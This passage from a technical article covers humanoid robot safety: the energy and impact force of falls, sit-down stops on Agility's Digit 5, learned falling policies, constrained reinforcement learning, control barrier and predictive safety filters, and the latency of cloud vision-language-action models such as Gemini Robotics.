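Here $\omega$ is the rod's turning rate as it reaches the floor. The top lands faster than an object dropped from the same height, which would reach 5.8 m/s. The mass cancels out, so a heavier robot lands no faster but has more energy. The same formulas give these values for four current humanoids:

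| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy released | Speed of the top at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 1.32 m | 230 J | 6.2 m/s |
| Unitree H2 | 70 kg | 1.82 m | 620 J | 7.3 m/s |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 90 kg | 1.90 m | 840 J | 7.5 m/s |
| Agility Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1.81 m | 1,150 J | 7.3 m/s |

Unlike a rod, a real robot has knees and hips that bend, which usually makes the top land more slowly, and friction in the joints absorbs some of the energy. The feet may slide, and the centre of mass ends up perhaps 10 cm above the floor instead of on it. But a robot that is walking or carrying a box when it loses power has more energy than the formula gives.

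A person standing nearby gets hit before the robot reaches the floor. The top of the 1.7 m rod is at an adult's chest height, 1.3 m, when the rod leans by 40°, and by then it is moving at 3.4 m/s. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robot arms that work next to people, limits a brief impact on the chest to 280 N, a level based on the onset of pain. It gives no such allowance for the head. It also has a simple model for converting the force limit into a speed limit:

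$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{chest}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}$$

In the model, the chest is a 40 kg mass behind a spring of stiffness $k = 25{,}000$ N/m. The top of a pivoting rod has an effective mass of one third of the rod's mass, which here is 23 kg. These values give a speed limit of 0.46 m/s. The falling robot hits at about seven times that speed, which gives a peak force of roughly 2,100 N. The model isn't designed for impacts this hard, so 2,100 N is only a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would bring it down to the 280 N limit.

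If a robot falls like a rod that starts at rest with a lean of 2°, it takes about 1.3 seconds to reach a person's chest and 1.5 seconds to reach the floor. Someone who is watching may have time to step back, but a worker with their back to the robot will not.

### Sitting down before the power goes off

The obvious remedy is to make the robot sit or kneel before the power goes off. Its controller bends the knees while keeping the centre of mass over the feet, until the knees or the seat also rest on the floor. A kneeling robot with enough of its body on the floor should not fall at all. Kneeling would hardly slow a fall if one did happen, since the top of a robot 1.1 m tall when kneeling would still land at 5.7 m/s.

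Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, arrived at this method in stages. Its paper *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new danger to people. Agility next put a safety computer on board, separate from the main control system, which can step in when the main system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop that works if communication fails. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind barriers.

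The onboard safety computer meets *performance level d*, according to Automation World. Under the standard that defines these levels, its safety function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. But the rating doesn't cover the battery, motors, tilt sensor and balance controller, which must all keep working for another second or two after the computer orders the robot to sit.

A robot is more likely to fall while sitting down for a stop than its average fall rate would suggest, because stops are most likely when something has already gone wrong. A slipping gear or a false tilt reading that triggers the stop can also make the robot fall as it sits. If a robot fell once in 400 hours and the falls came at random, the chance of a fall during a two-second sit would be only about one in 720,000. The safety computer can still cut the power if the sit fails, but then the robot falls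 anyway.

Engineers can make the fallback gentler by connecting each motor's wires to each other. The motor then acts as a brake that needs no battery power, so the legs sag instead of buckling. This slows the collapse but doesn't control which way the robot falls.

### A humanoid that kneels when people approach

In September 2026 Agility presented Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, a programmed safety response that the headline jokingly calls "fear".

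When a person is some way off, Digit 5 moves aside or stands still to let them pass, and it may sit if they come very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Standing still is not a safe state, because the robot's motors must keep balancing its 129 kg. Of the three responses, only sitting prepares the robot for a loss of power.

Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, would say only that the sensors are of a few different vision-based types. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* lists cameras and depth sensors. The software that detects people runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computer from NVIDIA. It has what NVIDIA calls a safety island, a small processor with its own power supply and clock, physically isolated from the main processors. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that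 a separate safety controller triggers the responses when someone gets too close.

So the trigger is separate from the main control system, where a learned policy would normally run, but that system may still control the movement that follows. None of these descriptions covers which software balances the robot as it sits down, or what happens if that software has failed. Detecting people also relies on AI, so a separate processor protects against a crash of the main computer but not against a detector that misses a crouching worker.

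As for speed, Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot responds in real time, without giving a reaction time. The distance it needs is easy to estimate:

$$S = v_p\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{sit}}) + R$$

Here $v_p$ is the person's walking speed, for which safety calculations usually assume 1.6 m/s, and $R$ is how far the robot can reach by falling, at least its own height. If detection takes 0.2 seconds and sitting takes 2, both of them guesses, then

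$$S = 1.6 \times 2.2 + 1.8 \approx 5.3\ \text{m}.$$

A camera can spot someone at that distance in an open hall, but not at a blind corner. A worker who appears 2 metres away comes within range of a fall about a tenth of a second later, long before the robot has finished sitting. For those two seconds, the worker's safety depends on the robot keeping its balance during a sudden manoeuvre. NVIDIA also offers software that uses cameras on the building to detect people outside the robot's view. That would help at corners, but the warning has to reach the robot over a connection, and a lost connection has already caused problems for Agility.

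Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told the consultancy McKinsey in *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had solved this problem. Melonee Wise, then a senior executive at Agility, had been more cautious, telling Tech Briefs that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". (*Cooperatively safe* robots share a space with people without handling the same object at the same time.) Digit 5 has no record of working among people yet, since early access begins in the first half of 2027 and Velagapudi says the safety case is still under construction. The 65,000 hours that Digits have worked for customers come from earlier models behind barriers, so they provide good evidence about wear and ordinary falls but very little about collisions with people.

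### Learning to fall

Some falls are unavoidable, and researchers have trained policies to make them less damaging. The reward typically penalises hard impacts, especially on fragile parts. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the robot learned to form a triangle with its arms, which distributes the impact over several motors and body parts. It also spread its legs to lower its centre of mass, and kept its head, torso and pelvis from hitting the floor hard.

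The policy used a triangle without being instructed to. People fall differently because they can risk injuring an arm to protect the head, and the arm heals. A robot's metal arm absorbs little of the shock and can't repair itself, so the policy has to protect the arm too.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines learned falls with soft protectors on the robot's body. Motion imitation worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which often failed to find a stable solution because a fall involves many sudden contacts and a complicated reward. The robot learned to turn so that the protected areas hit the floor first, and in forward falls it used its knees and arms to absorb energy. Recordings showed smoother deceleration and quicker recovery. The researchers caution that training for falls in more varied situations will need far more demonstrations.

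*SafeFall* (2025) describes a small network that detects when a Unitree G1 can no longer avoid falling and then hands control to a protective policy. Compared with unprotected falls, the policy reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4%, and it prevented 99.3% of collisions with the robot's vulnerable parts. This is a large improvement for the robot's owner, but it may not be enough to protect a bystander. If the 2,100 N blow to the chest were also reduced by 68.3%, about 670 N would remain, more than twice the limit.

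A learned fall also needs power, working motors, a correct tilt reading and a well-timed warning. If the warning comes too early, the robot throws itself down when it could have recovered, and if it comes too late, there is no time to move the arms. The soft protectors need none of these, and their tests included cutting the power while the robot was dancing, when no falling policy could help.

Movements that protect a falling robot can endanger people nearby. Spreading its legs and bracing its arms reduces damage to the robot, but the limbs then sweep a wider area and could hit someone. If a child is in front of the robot, the safest fall for the child may be backwards with the arms tucked in, even if the robot lands on its battery and breaks. A policy that receives only joint angles and tilt cannot detect the child, and a reward that counts only damage to the robot would train it to fall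 forwards even if it could. Padding is one of the few measures that protect both the robot and people.

### Robots that have less far to fall

A lower, lighter body can remove much of the problem. Unitree's four-legged A1 weighs 12.7 kg and carries its trunk about 0.25 m above the floor, so it has about 31 J of potential energy to lose in a fall, a twentieth of the humanoid's. When its power fails, it drops onto its belly, which is more likely to trap someone's fingers than cause a head wound.

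A tall robot could fold instead. If its knees and hips bend freely and in the right directions, the trunk comes down almost vertically and the robot stays close to where it stood. This requires no working electronics, but nothing can be in the way, such as a box in the robot's arms. Digit 5's new legs let it get closer to the floor than earlier models could, but its published safety response is a powered sit, not a passive collapse.

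Wheels help only if the base is wide. The Atlas on scooter wheels balances actively and would fall like the legged one. A humanoid torso on a broad, heavy base stays upright without power as long as its centre of mass remains above the base. It can still tip if it brakes too hard. The limit is

$$a_{\text{tip}} = g\,\frac{b}{h},$$

where $b$ is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the base and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. With $b = 0.3$ m and $h = 0.9$ m, the robot tips at 3.3 m/s². Placing the battery low enough to bring $h$ down to 0.5 m raises the limit to 5.9 m/s². The brakes must therefore stay below the limit even in an emergency, and someone has to keep the robot off steep ramps. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled robots and a bigger risk near people. A wheeled base cannot climb stairs, but most warehouse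 floors have none.

The last option is to keep people out of reach, and it is the only one that works when everything on the robot has failed. A fence has to be strong enough to stop the robot or stand farther away than the robot can reach if it stumbles and falls with its arms outstretched. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complains that 150 robots in a warehouse would each need a 10-by-20 enclosure, which would take up about 2,800 square metres in total if he means feet. Fenced robots also could not work in the aisles that people use. Committees are still drafting the first international safety standard for industrial robots that can lose their balance, so for now each manufacturer has to make its own case for removing the fence.

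## Keeping a learned policy within safe limits

When a robot isn't fenced off, software has to keep it within limits, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum torque at each joint. Engineers can build these limits into training, so that the policy learns to stay within them. They can also add a safety filter, which checks the trained policy's commands while the robot runs.

### Limits during training

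In an ordinary reward, breaking a limit costs points, and enough extra speed can win the points back. *Constrained reinforcement learning* scores safety separately. Each step produces a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 whenever a joint exceeds its torque limit and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

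Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return as before, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run, and $d$ is the highest expected cost that the engineers will accept.

PPO maximises a single number, so the usual method combines the two scores into one, called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The policy's weights change to increase $\mathcal{L}$. After each round, the software also adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$:

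$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint, which rises when the policy is over its limit and can fall when it is under.

Suppose the budget $d$ is 5, the policy's average cost is 9, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.05. The update raises $\lambda$ to $0.5 + 0.05 \times (9 - 5) = 0.7$. Before the update, an action with a reward advantage of 2 that adds 3 to the expected cost scored $2 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$, so training made it more likely. Its score is now $2 - 0.7 \times 3 = -0.1$, so training makes it less likely.

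The penalty for unsafe behavior changes only after the amount of unsafe behavior has changed, so it lags behind the policy. Violations accumulate while the penalty is too low. It then keeps rising until unsafe behavior is back within the limit, by which time the policy may be far too cautious. Any feedback loop that corrects too late has this instability, and researchers have borrowed remedies from control engineering. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings by estimating the disturbances that push unsafe behavior away from its target level, though so far only in simulation.

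Even when the weight on the cost is stable, $J_c$ is an average, like $J$, so the constraint can allow rare but severe accidents. Suppose a run's cost is the number of newtons by which the robot's hardest contact with a person exceeds the 280 N limit for the chest, and $d$ is 1. A policy that touches nobody in 999 runs and exceeds the limit by 1,000 N in the next one has an average cost of 1, as does a policy that exceeds the limit by 1 N in every run. Both meet the constraint equally well, although the first could kill someone.

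The alternative is to require safety in every state the robot passes through. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that using a single multiplier, or penalty weight, for all states tends to make the policy too cautious in safe places and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks can assign large multipliers to safe states near a hazard, or stop assigning them to a hazard that the policy no longer visits. The researchers therefore add a squared penalty that takes effect at once, before the multipliers have adjusted, and prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions.

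### Eleven kinds of constraint on a two-legged robot

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, tried constrained training on Bolt, a light open-source robot with two legs, no arms and feet that touch the ground at a single point. They limited how often the robot broke each constraint, instead of its average cost:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[c_i > 0\right] \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every constraint } i$$

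The walking task had eleven kinds of constraint. Six protected the robot, for example by limiting joint torque and the force on each foot. Three kept its posture normal, and two defined the gait. With these constraints, the reward needed only two terms, for speed and turning rate, whereas the reward for the factory-patrol G1 had seven.

In the method the researchers call *constraints as terminations*, the software may end the run at random when the simulated robot breaks a constraint, just as it ends the run after a fall. The factory-patrol G1 lost about 200 points of future reward when it fell, so a 10% chance of ending the run would lose it about 20 points on average. The method uses no multiplier.

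The policy worked on the real Bolt robot without further training. Roux and colleagues pushed Bolt more than 300 times with a stick that measured force. As an example of its robustness, they cite a one-second push equal to 4% of its weight, which would change its speed by about 0.4 m/s. Random pushes in training had changed its speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction. Bolt also recovered when someone pulled a carpet from under it. At higher speeds it drifted from the commanded speed, partly because it could not measure its speed over the ground.

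The evidence that the real robot respected its force limit is weaker. The researchers conclude that it did because the average force on a supporting foot was about 90% of the robot's weight. But the limit applies to peak forces, and the ground has to support a walking robot's weight on average however hard its feet land, so this average doesn't show whether the robot stayed within the limit.

Nothing enforces the constraints after training ends. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train a walking policy for the Unitree H1 humanoid. On the real robot, the policy broke joint limits about ten times a second, and nine of those ten violations involved torque limits it had been trained to respect.

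### Control barrier functions

A safety filter takes the command $u_{\text{policy}}$ from the policy and finds the closest command that meets a safety condition:

$$u = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety condition}$$

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. The most common condition uses a *control barrier function* $h$, a number that is positive when the robot is within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter requires

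$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall fast. At the limit it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, $h$ stays above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts within its limit never crosses it.

Take a robot walking at speed $v$ towards a person who is standing still. If $D$ is the distance between them and $D_{\min}$ is the closest permitted distance, then $h = D - D_{\min}$ and $\dot{h} = -v$. The condition becomes a speed limit:

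$$v \le \alpha\,(D - D_{\min})$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a margin of 0.5 m, the robot may move at up to 1 m/s from 1.5 m away and up to 0.5 m/s from 1 m. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged until the robot is 1.3 m away.

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s also reduces $h$, so the limit becomes $v \le (D - 0.5) - 1.6$. At 1.5 m the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away. A filter that treats people as stationary would let it advance at 1 m/s.

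Old sensor readings cause a similar error. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, a robot moving at 1 m/s has covered another 0.2 m since it was taken. A reading of 1.5 m then means a true distance of 1.3 m, where the speed limit is 0.8 m/s. If the person is also approaching at 1.6 m/s, the true distance is 0.98 m.

Whether the delay leads to a violation depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a person standing still, the robot slows down early enough to stay outside the margin even with old readings. With $\alpha = 5$, it may continue at 1 m/s until the reading falls to 0.7 m. By then it is actually 0.5 m from the person, and it goes another 0.1 m before it stops and backs out. Engineers can prevent this by subtracting from each reading the distance by which the gap could have shrunk during the delay. For a person standing still and $\alpha = 1$, this lowers the speed limit at a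 reading of 1.5 m from 1 to 0.83 m/s.

A high $\alpha$ also requires harder braking. A robot that follows the speed limit exactly must decelerate at $\alpha v$, which at 1 m/s is 1 m/s² with $\alpha = 1$ and 5 m/s² with $\alpha = 5$. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 allows at most 4.9 m/s².

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of $\alpha$ on a simulated G1 walking near areas that stood for people. Its filter changed only the commanded velocity and treated the robot as a disc of 0.4 m radius that could change speed instantly. The table gives the results of 4,096 runs per setting.

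| Filter setting | Runs that stayed out of the area | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| $\alpha = 5$ | 94.80% | 2,373 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 improved the return by only 0.5% but multiplied the number of unsafe runs by 18. With $\alpha = 0$, the filter never lets the robot reduce its distance, yet about two runs still ended in the protected area, presumably because the disc leaves out the swaying and limb movements of a walking humanoid.

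### Reachability analysis and predictive filters

A barrier function works only if the robot can always find a command that meets the condition. *Reachability analysis* calculates where such a command exists. Let $g(s)$ measure how badly state $s$ breaks the limit, with positive values for a violation. The worst violation that the robot will suffer from then on, if it acts as well as possible, is

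$$V(s) = \max\left\{\, g(s),\; \min_{a} V(s') \right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The robot can stay safe only if $V(s) \le 0$.

For a robot that can brake at a rate $b$, this becomes $D - D_{\min} \ge v^2/2b$. At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 m of space beyond the margin. If it has only 0.6 m, it has not yet broken the limit but can no longer avoid doing so.

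The exact calculation has to cover every possible state. With 100 values each for distance and speed, there are 10,000 combinations. A robot with 12 joints has 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds, which gives $10^{48}$ combinations before counting the trunk. Researchers therefore simplify the robot or train a network to approximate $V$.

A *predictive filter* simulates the next moments with the policy in control and intervenes if the simulated robot breaks a limit. Google's researchers used a simple version of this check in simulation before handing control back from their recovery policy.

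| Method | What it assumes | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid $h$ and an accurate model, often a simplified one | The closest command that meets the condition, at every step |
| Reachability analysis | A model that covers every relevant state and disturbance | In advance, which states the robot can keep safe |
| Predictive filter | A good simulator and knowledge of the surroundings for the next few moments | Simulated futures, during operation |

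A barrier filter is fast because it uses only the present state. A predictive filter can use a complete model of the robot, but it takes longer to run and can miss a hazard just beyond the period it simulates.

### Networks that predict a collision

In *Agile But Safe* (2024), He, Zhang and colleagues used a learned form of reachability on the four-legged Unitree Go1. A fast policy moved the robot past obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s, using 11 distances that software extracted from camera images. A second network, trained on 200,000 simulated runs of that policy, estimated whether the robot would reach its goal without a collision. When the estimate indicated too much risk, the software searched for a velocity that the network rated as safe, and a recovery policy made the robot follow it.

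The researchers tested the system in a simulated 5.5 by 4 m area with eight obstacles. They also trained a policy with the Lagrangian method for comparison.

| Controller | Collided | Ran out of time | Reached the goal | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 21.7% | 1.0% | 77.3% | 2.39 m/s |
| Policy trained with a multiplier | 9.1% | 13.5% | 77.4% | 1.41 m/s |
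| Fast policy with recovery | 5.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% | 2.08 m/s |

The recovery policy hardly changed how often the robot arrived. It mainly replaced collisions with runs where the robot was too slow, which is better if the obstacle is a person. The policy trained with a multiplier was much slower even when it succeeded. On the real robot, the full system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites.

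At first, He and colleagues labelled every moment before a collision in the network's training data as equally safe. When they relabelled the last ten steps so that the danger rose gradually, the collision rate fell from 14.7% to 5.7%. The network predicts the behaviour of one policy, so engineers who retrain that policy need to retrain the network too.

FAITH, from October 2026, handles cases where no safe command exists. One network predicts the worst future intrusion into the protected area, and another changes the policy's commands to prevent it. The policy trains with this filter in place, so it learns to work within the filter's corrections. In the walking test, FAITH matched the safest barrier filters at 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

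In a second test, a hard push at the start often made an intrusion unavoidable. An ordinary barrier filter cannot select a command in that case, because none meets its condition. FAITH's filter chooses the command with the least predicted intrusion, and the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. Falling policies that protect only the robot lack this behaviour. FAITH kept the robot out of the area in 85.45% of runs, against 84.52% for the best barrier filter, a difference that could be due to chance.

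A real G1 also fell away from a stack of boxes after a strong push. Zhang and colleagues present this as a demonstration and give no failure rates. The robot's laser scanner updated ten times a second, so its data could be 0.1 seconds old before any other delay. The team did not measure how this affected safety.

### Filters on real humanoids

Some filters don't need access to the policy. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) places a filter between the operator and the walking controller of a Unitree G1. The filter changes the commanded velocity, so it also works with Unitree's built-in controller, whose workings the researchers did not know.

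A walking robot never follows its commands exactly. The researchers recorded about six minutes of walking with each controller and trained a network to predict the range of likely errors. Their filter then applies the barrier condition to the average outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h_{k+1}\right] \ge a\,h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the margin at step $k$, and $a$ is the share of it that the robot must keep, on average, at the next step. Unlike $\alpha$ above, a higher $a$ makes the robot more cautious. If the errors have a known maximum size, a theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the robot breaks the safety limit within a set number of steps. Engineers choose an acceptable risk, and the software calculates $a$ from it.

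The bound covers only a short interval (ten steps of 0.01 seconds in the simulations), and the risks of successive intervals add up. With a risk of 1% per interval, the bound reaches 100% after ten seconds and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total below 1% for an hour would require a risk below about 3 in 10 million per interval. However, the bound overestimates the risk, and violations in the simulations were much rarer than the chosen risk allowed.

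In controlled tests with a single obstacle, a standard barrier filter either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long. With SHIELD, the robot got past the obstacle. Outdoors, an operator steered the G1 straight at pedestrians, and SHIELD guided it around them. Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for these walks. Their proof covers one obstacle at a time, and the six minutes of data come from walking without obstacles and may not include any stumbles.

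The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues built for the H1 works on individual joints. It limits their acceleration, because a moving joint cannot stop instantly. For a joint at angle $q$ with an upper limit $q_{\max}$, its least cautious form is

$$\ddot{q} \le -k\,\dot{q} + \frac{k^2}{4}\,(q_{\max} - q).$$

If $k = 10$ per second, a joint 0.2 rad from its limit and moving towards it at 1 rad/s must have an acceleration of at most $-10 + 25 \times 0.2 = -5$ rad/s², so it has to start slowing down. The filter combines this rule with limits on torque, joint speed and collisions between parts of the body. It runs 400 times a second and takes about 0.35 milliseconds each time.

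| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 |

Total violations fell by 92%, almost entirely because the torque violations disappeared. Joint-speed violations fell by only 24%, and with a second version of the filter they rose to 1.32 per second. In simulation, both versions prevented every violation.

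### Shield-Loco: checking footsteps in advance

A filter that treats the robot as a moving disc cannot tell it where to put its feet. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, designed a predictive filter for a Unitree Go2 that had to cross a cluttered floor without stepping on objects such as phones, packages and cables. The walking policy receives target positions for the feet and runs 50 times a second, with its weights frozen. The filter replans the footsteps three times a second:

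1. It simulates the next five planned footsteps, with the policy in control and a complete physical model of the robot.
2. If the simulated robot breaks no limit, the plan goes to the policy unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the filter creates 512 random variations of the plan and moves any target that is too close to an obstacle to about 8 cm away from it.
4. It simulates all the variations and scores them. Good walking earns points, and touching an obstacle costs a large number of points. A small network estimates the score beyond the fifth footstep.
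5. It averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and searches again around the average. There are three rounds in total.
6. The policy receives the first target of the result, and the process starts again.

A variation with score $S$ gets a weight of $e^{\beta(S - S_{\text{best}})}$. If it scores 1 point below the best, its weight is 0.14 with $\beta = 2$ and 0.99 with $\beta = 0.01$, so a small $\beta$ keeps the search broad. The most successful version runs 20 searches with different values of $\beta$ and exchanges plans between them, which helps it escape from a mediocre plan that small changes cannot improve.

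In simulation, the robot made about 30 violations per run with Shield-Loco, fewer than with a barrier filter or a reachability filter. Shield-Loco also changed the planned footsteps less. Each time step in which the robot touched an obstacle counted as a violation, so 30 could mean one long scrape or many brief touches. The comparison reflects the models as much as the methods, because the two simpler filters treated the robot as a unicycle, while Shield-Loco simulated its legs.

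Most of the remaining contacts did not come from unsafe footholds. A leg can knock over a box while it swings between two safe positions, and the policy sometimes took extra steps that were not in the plan. More computing made the problem worse, as these results for the version with 20 searches show:

| Rounds of search | Time per plan | Violations in the plan | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
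| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Six rounds produced the safest plans but also the most collisions, because the robot kept walking for more than half a second while the filter ran. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe that this trade-off applies to every predictive filter that runs while a robot is moving.

The real Go2 completed all its runs while an external computer with a desktop graphics card sent it foot targets through a cable. The researchers don't report how often it touched something. The filter has to know the shape and position of every obstacle beforehand, and in the simulations this information was perfect. It is realistic to have such information about warehouse shelves, but not about a dropped phone or a child's hand. The researchers don't claim to guarantee safety.

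### What a guarantee covers

The proof behind a barrier function holds for a model of the robot, which may not match the real one. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the H1's official computer model and the real robot differed by more than 8 kg, over 10% of its weight. Their filter estimates such errors as it runs and corrects for them, which leaves a smaller error in each joint's acceleration. If that error is never more than $\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most $\delta/k$. With $\delta = 5$ rad/s² and $k = 10$ per second, this is 0.5 rad/s. Engineers could lower the limit by that amount in advance, but only if they know $\delta$, and a hard footfall or a slipping gear may cause a larger error than they estimated. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a filter with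 the same kind of allowance on a humanoid with 33 joints. The tests included tai chi movements during which the robot's hands had to stay inside a boundary.

The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. If a camera system misses one person in a thousand, the filter has no $h$ for that person, and the robot may walk into them without violating any condition the filter checks. Even when a person is detected, the filter can use the wrong shape for them. SHIELD represented each obstacle in its controlled tests as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m, and an adult's outstretched arm reaches well beyond that.

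A filter covers only the hazards that engineers have written into it. In one of Muraccioli and colleagues' simulations, an operator commanded the H1 to walk faster than it could. The filter prevented every joint violation, but the robot still fell in every run, typically after about three seconds, because none of the filter's limits concerned falling. Adding more limits can make them conflict. On uneven ground, the H1's filter sometimes found no command that satisfied all of its limits. The software then either damped the joints or passed on the policy's own command with a cap on torque, and the filter's guarantee no longer applied.

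Some limits also need exceptions. A filter that keeps a robot's hand away from every object would stop it from pressing a switch. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator selects the target, and the filter ignores that object while keeping the robot away from the others. The robot's camera can measure the distance to each switch, but the operator has to know which one is safe to press.

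## Language and vision models that direct the robot

In some newer robots, a large AI model takes over part of the operator's job. It interprets the camera images and the instruction, then chooses what the robot should pick up, where to carry it and whom to give it to. A bad choice can hurt someone even if the robot executes it perfectly.

### Slow models above a fast controller

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. If someone asks a humanoid running it to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("embodied reasoning") examines the room and breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces the movements. As Parada explains, ER 2 then tracks progress until the task is done, and the robot can correct itself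 if a step fails.

ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, which removes pauses between steps. It has more difficulty judging how much of a task is complete. Innovation Post reports that when ER 2 had to place a task in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts out as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text as tokens, or numbered pieces of words. Engineers can reassign some rarely used tokens to movements, then train the model on recordings of people operating a robot remotely. RT-2, which Google presented in 2023, divided the range of each component of a movement into 256 steps. If a hand can move up to 10 cm either way in one command, each step is about 0.8 mm. Other VLAs have an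 extra network that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens.

These models are too slow to keep a humanoid upright, so a typical design has faster controllers below them:

| Layer | Where it runs | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (ER 2) | Google's servers | An answer in under a second |
| VLA (Gemini Robotics 2.5) | Google's servers | About 0.25 seconds from image to movement in the first version |
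| Walking and balance policy | The robot | 50 to 200 times a second |
| Joint controllers | The robot | 200 to 1,000 times a second |

Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, runs in the cloud, which adds delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The article doesn't say how long the delay is, but DeepMind published figures for the first Gemini Robotics in 2025. The large part of that model ran on a server and answered in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller part on the robot turned the answer into a batch of movement commands. The whole process took about 250 milliseconds, but because each batch contained many commands, the robot could still receive 50 a second.

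At that rate, each batch needs at least 13 commands to keep the robot moving until the next one arrives. If batches arrive every 0.25 seconds, the first command in each relies on an image that is 0.25 seconds old, and the last on one that is almost 0.5 seconds old. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, and a toppling humanoid's lean can more than double in 0.25 seconds.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model balances the robot's centre of gravity as it steps, squats and bends. A cloud model can choose postures that are easy to balance in, but a controller on the robot has to react when a foot slips and keep the robot upright if the connection fails. DeepMind offers a smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for robots that must work without a network, and developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

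### Harm that depends on context

The same robot movement, with the same speeds, forces and joint angles, can be useful or dangerous depending on who the robot is interacting with. For example, a robot might carry a kitchen knife across a room at walking pace, stop, and slowly hold it out, handle first. This is useful if a cook takes the knife but dangerous if a toddler does.

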